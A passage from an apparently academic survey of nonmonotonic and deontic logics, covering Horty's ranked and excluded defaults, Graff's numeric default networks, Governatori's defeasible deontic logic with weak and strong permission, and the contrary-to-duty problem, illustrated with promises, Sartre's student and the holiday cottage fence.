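
Nair and Horty expect any ranking of reasons to be transitive and to place no reason above itself, but they doubt that it will settle every conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in the Second World War who felt he ought both to join the Free French and to stay at home with his mother. It is hard to see how to compare the two duties. In another example, you have inadvertently promised each of two identical twins a private dinner tonight, and they would be equally disappointed if you cancelled. These reasons are easy to compare, but neither is stronger.

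In both cases there are two proper scenarios. On one of Horty's accounts, you ought to have dinner with each twin, though you cannot do both. On his other account, you ought to have dinner with one twin or the other. The second answer seems right for the twins but is less satisfying for the student, who presumably already knew that he should do one thing or the other. The ranking treats the cases alike, although they differ in at least one way. If one twin had also cooked, that would probably settle where to have dinner, but a free train ticket would not settle the student's choice.

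### Reasoning about the ranking

A fixed ranking of defaults cannot express Ross's view that promises normally, but not always, come before benevolence. Expressing it requires what *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calls a variable priority default theory, in which the ranking itself depends on further reasons.

Horty gives each default a name, so that other defaults can refer to it. If d₁ and d₂ name two defaults, the sentence d₁ ≺ d₂ states that the second has priority. To find out whether one default defeats another, you now check whether this sentence follows from the facts and the conclusions in the scenario. Ross's view needs four defaults:

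1. promised → meet
2. can help → help
3. ⊤ → d₂ ≺ d₁
4. life at stake → d₁ ≺ d₂

Here ⊤ is a sentence that is always true, so default 3 makes promises come first in the absence of other information. The facts also include d₃ ≺ d₄, that you have promised, that you can help and that you cannot do both. If somebody on the way to the café wants help with a piano, the only proper scenario contains defaults 1 and 3, and you should keep your appointment. If somebody is drowning, default 4 defeats default 3 and gives default 2 priority over default 1.

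Rankings that depend on conclusions, which in turn depend on rankings, may sound circular. Nair and Horty acknowledge this but say it is manageable, because you can guess a scenario and the ranking it implies, then check whether that ranking supports the same scenario.

Defaults that rank other defaults can themselves conflict, and then they need ranking too. Graff gives the example of a self-driving car that must either hit two pedestrians or swerve into a guardrail and injure its passenger. One default gives the pedestrians priority because there are two of them. Another, which Graff calls controversial, gives the passenger priority because the pedestrians crossed against a red light. There are then two proper scenarios, and the car should swerve in only one. If you add that the red-light default has priority, only the scenario in which the car stays on course remains. At some point someone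 has to supply a ranking that no further default supports, as Ross would expect.

### The officers and the window

When one rule's conclusion can trigger another rule, even a complete ranking may leave room for disagreement. Liao and colleagues compare three procedures for applying ranked rules using Horty's standard example, in which it is winter and Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three superior officers. The Captain, the lowest-ranking of the three, orders that the heat be on in winter. The Major orders that the window stay shut in winter. The Colonel, who outranks them both, orders that the window be open whenever the heat is on.

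The procedure that Liao and colleagues call Greedy applies the highest-ranking rule available at each step. The Colonel's order is not available at first because the heat is not yet on. O'Reilly therefore follows the Major's order to keep the window shut, and then the Captain's order to turn on the heat. The Colonel's order now applies, but O'Reilly cannot follow it because it contradicts his earlier conclusion that the window should stay shut.

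Reduction starts from a guess about the outcome. Suppose O'Reilly guesses that he should have the heat on and the window open. All three orders apply under this guess, so he drops their conditions and works through them by rank. The Colonel's order requires the window to be open, the Major's is blocked, and the Captain's requires the heat to be on, which matches the guess. If he guesses instead that the heat should be on and the window shut, the guess fails because the Colonel's order requires the window to be open.

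Optimization first selects the highest-ranking orders that O'Reilly can obey together. He can obey both the Colonel and the Major by leaving the heat off, so it keeps their orders and drops the Captain's. Given that it is winter, the selected orders imply only that the window should be shut.

| Procedure | Heat | Window | Officer disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | On | Shut | The Colonel |
| Reduction | On | Open | The Major |
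| Optimization | No instruction | Shut | The Captain, if the heat stays off |

Horty's definitions agree with Reduction. In any scenario that includes the Captain's order, the Colonel's order is triggered and defeats the Major's. A scenario without the Captain's order is not proper, because nothing in it conflicts with turning on the heat.

Liao and colleagues trace the difference between Greedy and Reduction to how each measures the strength of a chain of rules. In the chain from winter to heat to open window, the weakest link is the Captain's order, and if that sets the chain's strength, the chain loses to the Major's order. If the last link, the Colonel's order, sets its strength, the chain wins. They prove that the weakest-link and last-link principles reproduce Greedy and Reduction, respectively, whenever the rules are completely ranked. To reproduce Optimization, they have to reject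 every chain that uses a rule outside the selected set.

Under Greedy, the Colonel oddly loses to someone he outranks. The choice between the other two answers depends largely on whether O'Reilly may leave the heat off. A soldier probably may not, since no one has countermanded the Captain. But the answer seems different in a moral case with the same structure. A neighbour would be glad if you looked after her small child this evening, which is a weak reason to do it. You have promised to meet a friend, which is a stronger reason to go out. The strongest of the three reasons is that anyone looking after a small child must not leave it alone. Under Greedy, you should look after the child and then leave to meet your friend. Under Horty's definitions, you should look after the child, stay in and break your promise. Surely you should decline and meet your friend, which Optimization allows.

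Horty's definitions also give this answer if the facts include that you cannot both look after the child and meet your friend. The promise then conflicts directly with the kindness and defeats it. But someone has to notice that the duty to stay with the child is, for practical purposes, as fixed as a fact.

Once defaults are ranked, we also lose Reiter's guarantee that normal theories have extensions. Suppose the Colonel orders instead that whenever the heat is on, it should be off. If O'Reilly acts on the Captain's order, he triggers the Colonel's order, which defeats the Captain's. If he doesn't, nothing triggers the Colonel's order, and the Captain's is binding. So no scenario is proper. As with the ambulance rule, one can argue that the encoding is at fault.

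### Excluding a default

Your friend's phone call does not give you a stronger reason to stay away, so a ranking cannot represent it. Horty's solution uses the names of defaults again. The sentence Out(d) takes the default named d out of consideration, and he adds to the definition of "triggered" that Out(d) must not follow from the facts and the conclusions in the scenario. The rules for the café are then

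1. promised → meet
2. released → Out(d₁)

If you have promised and your friend has released you, the only proper scenario contains just default 2. The extension correctly leaves open whether you meet your friend. Because default 1 is no longer triggered, your promise is no longer a reason to go, whereas in the canal case it was still a reason but was outweighed.

Reiter's logic could also represent the release, but only by rewriting the rule about promises to mention it, which is unnecessary here. You can also add exceptions to the exception. If your friend released you because someone was threatening him, a third default can exclude default 2, and the promise counts again. This logic also handles the missed call. A default from "missed call" to "released" triggers default 2, and the only proper scenario is one in which you are released.

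Nair and Horty connect exclusion with an idea of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In Raz's example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The teaching is excellent, but the fees are high, and he worries about weakening his support for public education. He has also promised his wife to consider only their son's interests in such decisions. Raz holds that this promise is a reason to disregard certain other reasons, here the fees and the worry about public education, rather than an ordinary reason for choosing the school. In Horty's terms, the promise supports Out(d) for each default d based on those disregarded reasons, so even a modest educational advantage can decide the matter.

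John Pollock, who introduced the distinction between overriding and undercutting, held that an undercutter must be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts. Horty drops this condition, so a weak reason can exclude a strong one. In an example from Nair and Horty, Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael, who is less reliable than Eric, tells you that Eric is unreliable. It seems odd that her word should be enough to discredit his. But Horty's view looks right for promises. Your friend can release you from a solemn promise with a casual remark, because you made the promise to him. A doubtful release is different, but there the doubt is about whether he released you at all.

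Exclusion can also leave a theory without a proper scenario. If Eric says he is unreliable, his statement supports the conclusion that you should disregard it, but once you disregard it, that conclusion loses its support. Nair and Horty concede that Pollock's theory, unlike Horty's, accounts for this case.

### When weak reasons add up

So far, each reason has been compared with opposing reasons one at a time. Nair and Horty describe Max, whose distant relative is getting married at an inconvenient time. His aunts Olive and Petunia, whose company he enjoys, will both be there. He would stay at home if only one of them were going, but the chance to see both makes the trip worthwhile.

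Rankings give the wrong answer because the inconvenience has priority over seeing Olive and over seeing Petunia, so it defeats both defaults and Max stays at home. Adding more aunts would not change the result. Graff makes a similar point about harm. If a duty outranks each of many small harms, it outranks all of them together, and a machine that reasoned this way could cause a great deal of harm.

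One can add a default for seeing both aunts and rank it above the inconvenience. But as Nair and Horty say, it is implausible that this reason should have nothing to do with the reasons for seeing each aunt. Adding such defaults is also a lot of work, because ten small reasons can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and any of these might need its own place in the ranking.

It would be better to derive the strength of a combination of reasons from its parts, but the parts don't always predict the combination's effect. Nair and Horty imagine two symptoms that each suggest a different disease, both treatable with the same drug. Together, the symptoms suggest a third disease, for which the drug is not appropriate. Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of which reasons combine and how strong the result is.

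Graff's answer is to replace the ranking with numbers. His numeric default logic represents facts, possible conclusions and defaults as points in a network, with a weight on each connection. For a conclusion, you add up the inputs:

sum = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

where each v is the strength of an incoming default, positive if it favours the conclusion and negative if it counts against it, and each w is the weight of its connection. You accept the conclusion if the sum is above one threshold, and its negation if the sum is below another. For a default, you multiply the inputs instead, because they include the considerations that strengthen or weaken it.

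Suppose that seeing each aunt counts 3 in favour of going, the inconvenience counts 5 against, all connections and other inputs are 1, and both thresholds are 0. If only Olive is going, the sum is 3 − 5 = −2, and Max stays at home. If both aunts are going, the sum is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, and he goes, even though no one wrote a rule about pairs of aunts.

Multiplication handles the other interactions between considerations. If Petunia plans to leave early, one might halve her contribution. The sum is then 3 + 1.5 − 5 = −0.5, and Max stays at home again. If Olive cancels, multiplying her contribution by 0 corresponds to excluding the default. In Horty's logic, a consideration can strengthen a reason only relative to some other named reason. Graff thinks this is unnatural, since a close friend's suffering counts for more in general, and you should not have to list everything it now outweighs.

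Graff reports a proof that his system can reproduce the extensions of a restricted part of Horty's logic, but omits the details for lack of space. The restriction matters for moral conflicts because his networks cannot contain loops, and he notes that a statement such as ¬(meet ∧ rescue) would require one. He can still represent the canal case by treating the child as a direct reason against going to the café, much as he treats the car's choice as a single question about swerving.

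Adding also fails when reasons interfere with each other. If Olive and Petunia are not on speaking terms, seeing both may be worse than seeing only one, but the sum still goes up. Max also should not count the length of the trip and the hours it takes as two separate inconveniences. In both cases someone has to correct the network by hand, and Graff leaves the treatment of combined premises to future work.

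A more basic objection is that moral reasons don't come in units, so numbers give them a precision they lack. In the original example, Max reaches the same decisions whether each aunt counts for 3 or 4, because either way one aunt counts for less than the inconvenience and both together count for more. But if the wedding is abroad and the inconvenience rises to 7, the aunts add up to 6 at 3 each and Max stays at home, while at 4 each they add up to 8 and he goes. Whoever chose between 3 and 4 also settled this case, probably without having any view about it.

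Graff calls the numbers degrees of rightness, an idealized version of what people mean when they feel strongly, or only somewhat, that they should do something. He does not claim that they measure anything we could otherwise observe. He argues that they cannot be probabilities, because "the car ought to swerve" does not describe a fact that might or might not hold. He suggests that a network might learn its weights from people's judgments, but some of the functions he uses are unsuitable for the usual training method, and he describes the prospect as uncertain.

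The objection has more force for Sartre's student than for Max. Any two numbers are comparable, and each of Graff's weighted networks has exactly one extension. At best the student's reasons could cancel out, and then a free train ticket would decide whether he joined the Free French. But a plain ranking without numbers implies that forty aunts count for no more than one, which is as definite a claim as any weighting makes and much less plausible. One compromise would be to use a range of weightings and accept only the verdicts that all of them support. If each aunt counts for something between 3 and 4, Max should go to the wedding at home, and there is no verdict about the one abroad. The student would get no verdict either if some weightings favoured his mother and others the Free French, in each case by more than the value of a train ticket.

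## Defeasible logic and permission

Horty had to add a ranking of rules, and then a way of excluding rules, to default logic. Donald Nute's defeasible logic has counterparts of both built in. It also gives every set of rules a single set of conclusions, so there is no need to choose between extensions.

Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, describe the standard version. A defeasible theory consists of facts, rules and a ranking of the rules. The facts are beyond dispute. There are three kinds of rule:

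- A strict rule has no exceptions: penguin → bird.
- A defeasible rule establishes its conclusion unless something defeats it: bird ⇒ flies.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one: young ⤳ ¬flies. If you learn that the bird is young, you stop concluding that it flies, but you don't conclude that it can't.

(The plain arrow marked a default in Horty's notation. Here it marks a strict rule.)

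The ranking, or superiority relation, consists of statements such as r > s, which means that r prevails over s when both apply and their conclusions conflict. For example, one statement might rank the rule about penguins above the rule about birds. The logic does not infer rankings from specificity, so a doctor's rule about distressing news takes priority over the rule about honesty only if someone ranks it higher.

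In the deontic version, the facts describe what is the case and the rules produce obligations. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, work with rules such as

promised ⇒ O(meet)

and allow an obligation to serve as a condition of a further rule. To keep things simple, they leave out strict rules.

### How to prove an obligation

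To prove O(p):

1. Find an applicable rule that concludes O(p).
2. List every rule on the other side. These are the rules that make ¬p obligatory or permitted, and the defeaters for ¬p.
3. Go through the list. You can cross off a rule if it is inapplicable, or if some applicable rule for p is superior to it.

If you can cross off the whole list, p is obligatory. Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, give much the same procedure and note that several deontic logics follow it.

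A rule is applicable if all its conditions hold. A condition about the world, such as "drowning", holds if it is among the facts and fails otherwise. If the facts don't mention a drowning child, you can therefore discard the rule about drowning children.

A condition that is itself an obligation holds only if you have proved the obligation, and fails only if you have refuted it. You refute O(p) by showing that the procedure cannot succeed, either because every rule for O(p) is inapplicable or because no applicable rule for p outranks some applicable rule on the other side. Proofs and refutations must both start from the facts and finish in finitely many steps, so two rules cannot establish their conclusions just by supporting each other.

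Governatori and colleagues prove that a theory never yields both O(p) and O(¬p), as long as the ranking of rules contains no cycles and the facts include no conflicting obligations or permissions. Proving both would require every applicable rule on each side to be outranked by an applicable rule on the other, which is impossible when the rules are finite and their ranking has no cycles. The theory therefore never produces the pair of conflicting obligations that causes explosion in standard deontic logic.

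### The promise, the child and the phone call

The stories about the café need three rules:

1. promised ⇒ O(meet)
2. drowning ⇒ O(¬meet)
3. released ⤳ ¬meet

Rule 2 is superior to rule 1. Rule 3 is a defeater because your friend's phone call only undercuts the promise.

Suppose first that the only fact is "promised". Rule 1 applies. Rules 2 and 3 oppose it, but neither applies because "drowning" and "released" are not among the facts. So you ought to meet your friend.

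If we add "drowning" to the facts, rule 1 is still applicable, but so is rule 2. The proof of O(meet) now fails because no rule for meeting your friend is superior to rule 2. The proof of O(¬meet) succeeds because rule 2 supports it and is superior to rule 1, the only rule against it. You therefore ought not to meet your friend.

If the facts are "promised" and "released", rule 3 blocks the proof of O(meet), because rule 1 is not superior to it. You can't prove O(¬meet) either, because rule 2 is inapplicable and rule 3, a defeater, cannot establish anything. So you may go to the café or not. The defeater did not need a place in the ranking, because an unresolved conflict in this logic yields no conclusion, and a defeater only has to block a conclusion.

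Finally, suppose you promised and stay on the sofa, so the facts are "promised" and ¬meet. The proof of O(meet) is the same as in the first case, since none of its steps depends on whether you meet your friend. Governatori and colleagues treat O(meet) together with ¬meet as a violation. The two don't contradict each other, because in their logic an obligation to do something does not imply that you do it.

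If your friend released you under threat, add

4. promised, threatened ⇒ O(meet)

and make rule 4 superior to rule 3. You can still begin the proof from rule 1, and use rule 4 to cross off the defeater. Governatori and colleagues describe the rules on one side as a team, in which different members can deal with different opponents. But the members don't pool their strength, so Max still misses the wedding.

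Like the default that made the child an exception to the promise, rule 2 cancels your appointment even when a lifeguard is there and you can't help. Since obligations can be conditions, we can replace it with two rules and add a defeater for the lifeguard:

- drowning ⇒ O(rescue)
- O(rescue) ⇒ O(¬meet)
- lifeguard ⤳ ¬rescue

The second of these rules is now the one superior to the promise. When the lifeguard is there, the defeater blocks O(rescue), so the rule that keeps you from the café does not apply and you ought to keep your promise. Default logic could express this only with a separate priority statement and a repaired definition of defeat.

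In one respect defeasible logic is less informative than Horty's logic, in which the promise remains a reason at the canal but not after the phone call. In defeasible logic, rule 1 is applicable in both cases, because its only condition is that you promised. So you can't equate Ross's pro tanto obligations with the applicable rules, because you would also have to check whether a defeater has blocked those rules.

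### Comparison with default logic

If we don't declare rule 2 superior to rule 1, Reiter's logic gives two extensions in the canal case, one for each act. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) traces such extensions to applying the defaults in different orders. In defeasible logic the order makes no difference, because we have to deal with all the conflicting rules before we accept a rule's conclusion. Without the ranking, rules 1 and 2 block each other, and we can prove neither O(meet) nor O(¬meet).

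A skeptical reasoner in default logic would also accept neither. But the two approaches can come apart further down the line. Take Sartre's student again, and suppose a recruiter for the Free French is waiting for his answer. If he ought to leave, he ought to reply and accept. If he ought to stay, he ought to reply and decline. The rules are

1. country ⇒ O(leave)
2. mother ⇒ O(¬leave)
3. O(leave) ⇒ O(reply)
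4. O(¬leave) ⇒ O(reply)

with no ranking between the first two. If you write the corresponding defaults in Horty's logic, there are two extensions. The student leaves in one and stays in the other, and he replies in both. On the skeptical account he therefore ought to reply. In defeasible logic, rules 1 and 2 block each other, so you refute both O(leave) and O(¬leave). That makes rules 3 and 4 inapplicable, and the student has no duty to reply.

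A floating conclusion is one that two conflicting arguments support by different routes. Defeasible logic does not draw such conclusions, which is sometimes reasonable. Suppose one passerby tells you that your friend is in hospital in Leeds, and another says that your friend is in hospital in York. Either report would mean that your friend is not at the café. But at least one of them is wrong, and since they contradict each other about the city, they may both be wrong that your friend is in hospital at all. Under a skeptical reading of default logic, you would still conclude that your friend is not at the café.

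The student's case is different because neither of his duties is a false report. He has a real reason to leave and a real reason to stay, and whichever he acts on, he should answer the letter. Defeasible logic seems too cautious here. Adding a direct rule that people who have received an offer ought to reply can fix this, but someone has to notice that the rule is missing.

Defeasible logic does better with the three strangers at the canal, whose rules had no extension in default logic. In the deontic version, Ann's rule becomes

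drowning, ¬O(Ben) ⇒ O(Ann)

where the condition ¬O(Ben) holds if you can refute O(Ben). To prove that Ann ought to go in, you have to refute Ben's duty, which requires proving Carla's, which requires refuting Ann's. You go round in a circle and never finish, so you can neither prove nor refute any of the three duties. That is unhelpful to the child, but the damage stays local. A rule about calling an ambulance still works.

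Like Horty's logic, this one concludes that Corporal O'Reilly ought to turn on the heat and open the window. The procedure compares only the last rule in each chain, so it also gives the same odd answer as Horty's in the case of the neighbour's child, that you should look after the child and break your promise.

### Speed and its price

Deciding whether a default theory has an extension is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. By contrast, Governatori and colleagues prove that one can compute all the obligations and permissions of a deontic defeasible theory in linear time. They build on Michael Maher's linear-time algorithm for defeasible logic without obligations.

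The algorithm shrinks the theory step by step. It first deletes the facts from the conditions of every rule, since those conditions hold, and discards rules whose conditions fail. A rule with no conditions left is applicable, and the algorithm compares it with the remaining rules for the opposite conclusion. It then deletes any obligation it establishes from the conditions of other rules, discards rules that require an obligation it has refuted, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

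At first sight this looks quadratic, because the algorithm may have to search all the rules for each new conclusion. But every deletion leaves less to search. The total number of deletions cannot exceed the number of conditions and conclusions that were there to begin with. If you double the length of the rulebook, you roughly double the time, whereas each additional default in Reiter's logic doubles the number of combinations to try. (The measure of size counts the rules and the sentences in them, but not the statements that rank one rule above another, which could be much more numerous.)

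Di Florio and colleagues ask when an explanation of a legal conclusion is stable, meaning that no further facts could upset it. In their example, a credit licence permits someone to engage in credit activities, but insolvent people are banned. Having a licence is an unstable explanation of why someone may lend money, because it fails if she turns out to be insolvent. Her insolvency would be a stable explanation of the ban, because it holds whatever other facts emerge. They show that deciding whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete, which is as hard as an NP-complete problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged. So you can work out quickly that someone may lend money, but it may take much longer to find out whether any further fact could change that.

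The main tradeoff for speed is a less expressive language. Conclusions have to be literals, which are simple sentences such as "meet" or their negations. You cannot write the rule that Smith ought to fight or perform alternative service, because "or" is not allowed in a conclusion. You could instead write that if he ought not to fight, he ought to perform alternative service. This gives the right answer for Smith, but only after you have done part of the reasoning yourself.

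The logic also doesn't treat two acts as incompatible unless they are a literal and its negation. If the rules say only "promised ⇒ O(meet)" and "drowning ⇒ O(rescue)", both obligations follow, even though you cannot fulfil both. That is why the canal case needed a rule from O(rescue) to O(¬meet). It would be fairer to add the reverse rule too, from O(meet) to O(¬rescue), but then you can't settle either obligation without first settling the other, unless someone ranks the duty to rescue above the new rule.

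Governatori and Mullins argue that in law, both obligations should often follow. They cite a 1990 English case about a company that planned to use two ships, *Super Servant 1* and *Super Servant 2*, for two contracts. The second ship sank, and the company decided it could not carry out one of the contracts. The court held that the company had broken that contract and had to pay damages. If the obligation had vanished because it conflicted with the other, there would have been nothing to compensate. Two incompatible obligations are less useful to someone standing at the canal who wants to know what to do.

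The logic also lacks inheritance, the principle that obligations pass to their logical consequences. Governatori and Mullins discuss a law against camping on public streets at any time. The philosopher Lou Goble remarks that a camper could hardly plead that the law never mentioned Thursday night. John Broome replies that the camper has broken the law against camping at any time, and that there is no separate law about Thursdays. Now suppose a second law permits camping on Tuesdays. Unrestricted inheritance would give a prohibition on Tuesday camping that contradicts it. Governatori and Mullins side with Broome, but suggest that legal systems probably contain a defeasible version of inheritance:

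O(X) and (X → Y) ⇒ O(Y)

This rule gives the expected result for Thursday, and the specific permission defeats it on Tuesday. However, the rule cannot be expressed in the fast logic, whose rules contain only literals, obligations and permissions.

### Weak and strong permission

Weak permission is the absence of a prohibition, so in defeasible logic p is weakly permitted if you can refute O(¬p). It is strongly permitted if a rule grants permission and conflicting rules don't defeat it. You prove P(p) the same way as an obligation, except that the only conflicting rules are those that make ¬p obligatory. Two permissions never conflict, since you can be free to do something and free not to do it.

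Self-defence shows what a permissive rule adds. The rules might be

1. ⇒ O(¬force)
2. attacked ⇒ P(force)

with rule 2 superior to rule 1. Rule 1 has no conditions, so it always applies, and if nobody attacks you, you ought not to use force. If somebody does, rule 2 is applicable. Its only opponent is rule 1, which you can cross off, so P(force) follows. The proof of O(¬force) now fails because rule 2 stands in its way.

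If we had written "attacked ⇒ O(force)" instead, the rule would also defeat the prohibition, but a victim who ran away would violate a duty to use force. Governatori and colleagues make the same point about a "U-turn permitted" sign. If we encode the sign as an obligation that prevails over the general ban on U-turns, every driver who reaches it has to turn round.

The right of self-defence has limits, which can be exceptions to the exception. Once the attacker has given up, you may not go on hitting him:

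3. attacked, surrendered ⇒ O(¬force)

If rule 3 is superior to rule 2, it restores the prohibition. Governatori and colleagues specify that only an obligation rule can beat a permission in this way. A second permission or a defeater would leave nothing to support the prohibition.

Without the statement that rule 2 is superior to rule 1, the two rules block each other. Force is then no longer prohibited, so it is weakly permitted, but P(force) does not follow. In *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) use a simpler approach in which something is obligatory if the rules imply it and there is no strong permission to the contrary. This suits self-defence, but without rankings a duty cannot outrank a permission, so the permission's conditions have to exclude the case where the attacker surrenders.

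The defeater "attacked ⤳ force" would block the prohibition as well as a permissive rule would. Governatori and colleagues find little difference between the two, and describe a version of their logic in which defeaters also grant strong permissions. In the basic version, the two differ when a permission is a condition of another rule. For example, if the rule is that people who were permitted to use force ought not to go to prison for it, the court needs P(force) as a premise, which neither a defeater nor weak permission provides.

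Governatori and Mullins imagine tax rules that depend on which kind of permission someone has. Anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year has to pay Italian tax on her worldwide income. Citizens of countries with a tax treaty are exempt if they keep their fiscal residence there. Anyone who is exempt for some other reason, and chooses not to pay in Italy, has to declare where she does pay. The exempt treaty citizen has a strong permission not to pay. Someone who stays only a hundred days has a weak permission, because the duty to pay never applied to her. Of the two, only she has to make the declaration.

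A strong permission can also make a difference when nothing forbids the act. If the legislature later adds a prohibition, a weak permission disappears, but a strong one blocks the prohibition unless somebody ranks the prohibition above it. This is presumably why people want freedom of speech written down even where nobody is censoring them.

### Weak permission when duties conflict

An act is weakly permitted if it is not prohibited. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, argues that several standard methods of reasoning with exceptions get weak permission wrong when obligations conflict, even though it seems easy for a machine to check whether an act is prohibited.

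His minimal example has two rules without conditions. To make it concrete, suppose that two officers of equal rank give O'Reilly opposite orders about the window:

- ⇒ O(open)
- ⇒ O(¬open)

W(p) means that p is weakly permitted. There are four arguments to consider, one each for O(open), O(¬open), W(open) and W(¬open). Governatori also includes arguments from each obligation to the matching strong permission, but these do not change the result. The arguments for the two obligations attack each other. The argument for O(¬open) also attacks the argument for W(open), since what is forbidden is not weakly permitted, and the argument for O(open) likewise attacks the argument for W(¬open).

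Under the first method, grounded semantics, you accept an argument only if nothing attacks it, or if arguments you have already accepted attack all its attackers. Each of the four arguments has an attacker, so you have no first argument to accept, and you accept none of them.

The second method, stable semantics, uses sets of arguments that do not attack each other and that attack every argument outside the set. There are two such sets, one with O(open) and W(open) and the other with O(¬open) and W(¬open). A skeptical reasoner accepts only what both sets contain, so it again accepts nothing.

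So on either method, you cannot conclude that O'Reilly ought to keep the window shut. By the definition of weak permission, he should therefore be permitted to open it, but neither W(open) nor W(¬open) follows. Governatori proves that the same thing happens in every theory of this kind that contains two applicable rules for opposite obligations. He proves a parallel result for logic programs under stable semantics (the basis of answer set programming) and well-founded semantics (the counterpart of the grounded method).

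This happens because weak permission depends on what you fail to conclude. In each stable set, one of the obligations holds, so the opposite act is not permitted there. You find that you can rely on neither obligation only by comparing the two sets after they are built, so you can't use that finding as a premise. In the grounded method, the obligations remain undecided rather than false.

In defeasible logic, the two orders block each other, so you refute both obligations and both acts are weakly permitted, as Governatori's definition requires. Governatori and colleagues accept this result for a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If nobody has ranked the rules, a driver in an emergency may enter or stay out.

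Governatori and Mullins conclude, by ruling out the alternatives, that when two legal duties conflict and nothing resolves the conflict, both acts are permitted. They reject the view that neither act is permitted because the driver would then act illegally whatever she did, and they assume that a legal system is consistent. They reject the view that the law has a gap because a judge has to decide the case, and the decision may depend on whether the act was permitted.

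Governatori's own example makes this answer harder to accept. In 2019 the Italian government banned the *Sea-Watch 3*, a charity's ship, from rescuing migrants near the Italian coast. Maritime law requires a ship to assist any vessel in distress nearby. As Governatori presents the law, it also requires a ship that is permitted not to assist to alert the authorities and keep clear of the area. Suppose a migrant boat is in distress close to the *Sea-Watch 3*, and nobody has ranked the ban against the duty to assist. The crew then have a duty to leave if the conflict produces a weak permission not to assist, but they may stay if it produces no permission.

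Avoiding the word "permission" doesn't help. If the last rule applies to ships that have no duty to assist, one can argue that the conflict has removed that duty, so the crew again have to leave. This seems a bad result, because doubt about whether to rescue people has become a duty to keep away from them. An Italian tribunal later ruled that maritime law prevailed in this case, which in effect supplied the missing ranking.

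A machine that treats whatever is not forbidden as allowed would face the same problem more often, with no tribunal to consult. In defeasible logic, two serious duties that block each other leave the machine as free as if it had neither duty. Suppose it has promised dinner to each of the identical twins, and under its rules each promise forbids dinner with the other twin. Neither dinner is then obligatory, so if the machine checks one act at a time, it can skip both. A skeptical reasoner in default logic would still conclude that the machine ought to have dinner with one twin or the other, but defeasible logic cannot express that conclusion because it has no "or".

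With grounded or stable semantics, the machine's behaviour depends on whether the program checks for a prohibition or a permission. If it checks for a prohibition on opening the window, it finds none and opens the window. If it checks for a permission, it finds none for opening the window and none for leaving it shut, though it has to do one or the other. The two checks agree in ordinary cases, so testing might not reveal the difference unless the tests include a conflict between duties.

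One remedy is to rank the rules in advance. Where no ranking exists, the program could at least distinguish acts that no applicable rule forbids from acts that one rule forbids and another requires, and refer the conflicts to a person. Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret (2018), in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*, classify both conclusions as undetermined, rather than refuted, when two arguments attack each other and neither prevails.

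This would not help with harmful acts that nobody thought to mention in the rules, which are therefore weakly permitted. For dangerous kinds of act, a rule set can instead follow the pattern of the self-defence rules, with a general prohibition and permissions for particular circumstances. If the list of permissions is incomplete, the machine will then do too little. For example, if it has a general rule against grabbing people, it will leave the child in the canal until somebody writes the exception.

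## Telling an exception from a violation

A rulebook that leaves out an exception makes people do too little. A logic can also make the opposite mistake of treating a violation as an exception. Your all-things-considered obligation to meet a friend lapses when you stop to save a child from a canal, but not when you just stay on the sofa. If staying on the sofa also cancelled the obligation, you would have nothing to apologize for, and you could escape any duty by ignoring it. An obligation that stayed in force at the canal would mean you did wrong whether or not you saved the child.

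When somebody hasn't done what people normally ought to do, it may be an exception or a violation. Van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, call telling the two apart the diagnostic problem. They propose to treat the case as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the rule. Their reason comes from law, where criminals should have as few opportunities as possible to excuse themselves by claiming that their behaviour was exceptional.

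But contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the duty to apologize, are also more specific than the obligations whose violation triggers them, so specificity alone cannot distinguish them from exceptions.

### The holiday cottage

The standard example comes from a 1996 paper by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. The regulations for a holiday cottage contain three rules:

1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
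3. If there is a dog, there must be a fence.

These are the ban, the colour rule and the dog rule. The dog rule states an exception to the ban, so an owner with a dog and a white fence has done nothing wrong. The colour rule presupposes that someone might break the ban. An owner with a white fence and no dog has violated the ban, though painting the fence green would have been worse.

Suppose a logic always prefers the more specific rule. *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference* (Delgrande, 2020) attributes to Horty's early work a test in which one obligation overrides another if its condition implies the other's condition and you cannot fulfil both. The ban applies unconditionally and the dog rule only if there is a dog, so the dog rule overrides the ban, as it should. But the colour rule applies only if there is a fence, and you cannot have both a white fence and no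 fence, so the colour rule wrongly overrides the ban too.

As a result, the ban stops applying once somebody puts up a fence. The owner of a white fence has then violated nothing, and the owner of a green one has violated only the rule about colour. If the presence of a fence blocks the inference that there should be no fence, the logic cannot represent the violation. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, credits Prakken and Sergot with raising this objection to several nonmonotonic logics of the 1990s.

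The mistake looks worse in James Forrester's 1984 example, where Smith should not kill Jones, but if he does, he should kill him gently. The same test implies that the duty to kill gently overrides the duty not to kill, so Smith is innocent if he kills Jones gently.

Time can separate the duties in some cases, but not at the cottage, where the ban and the colour rule apply to the same fence on the same afternoon. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. On Monday you ought to plan on helping her, and on Saturday, if you didn't help, you ought to apologize. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, also criticize the usual treatment of such duties over time. They add a notion of necessity to the logic of conditional obligation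 to help distinguish obligations within a context from ordinary conditional ones.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause trouble even without exceptions. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences, given here much as they appear in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025):

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
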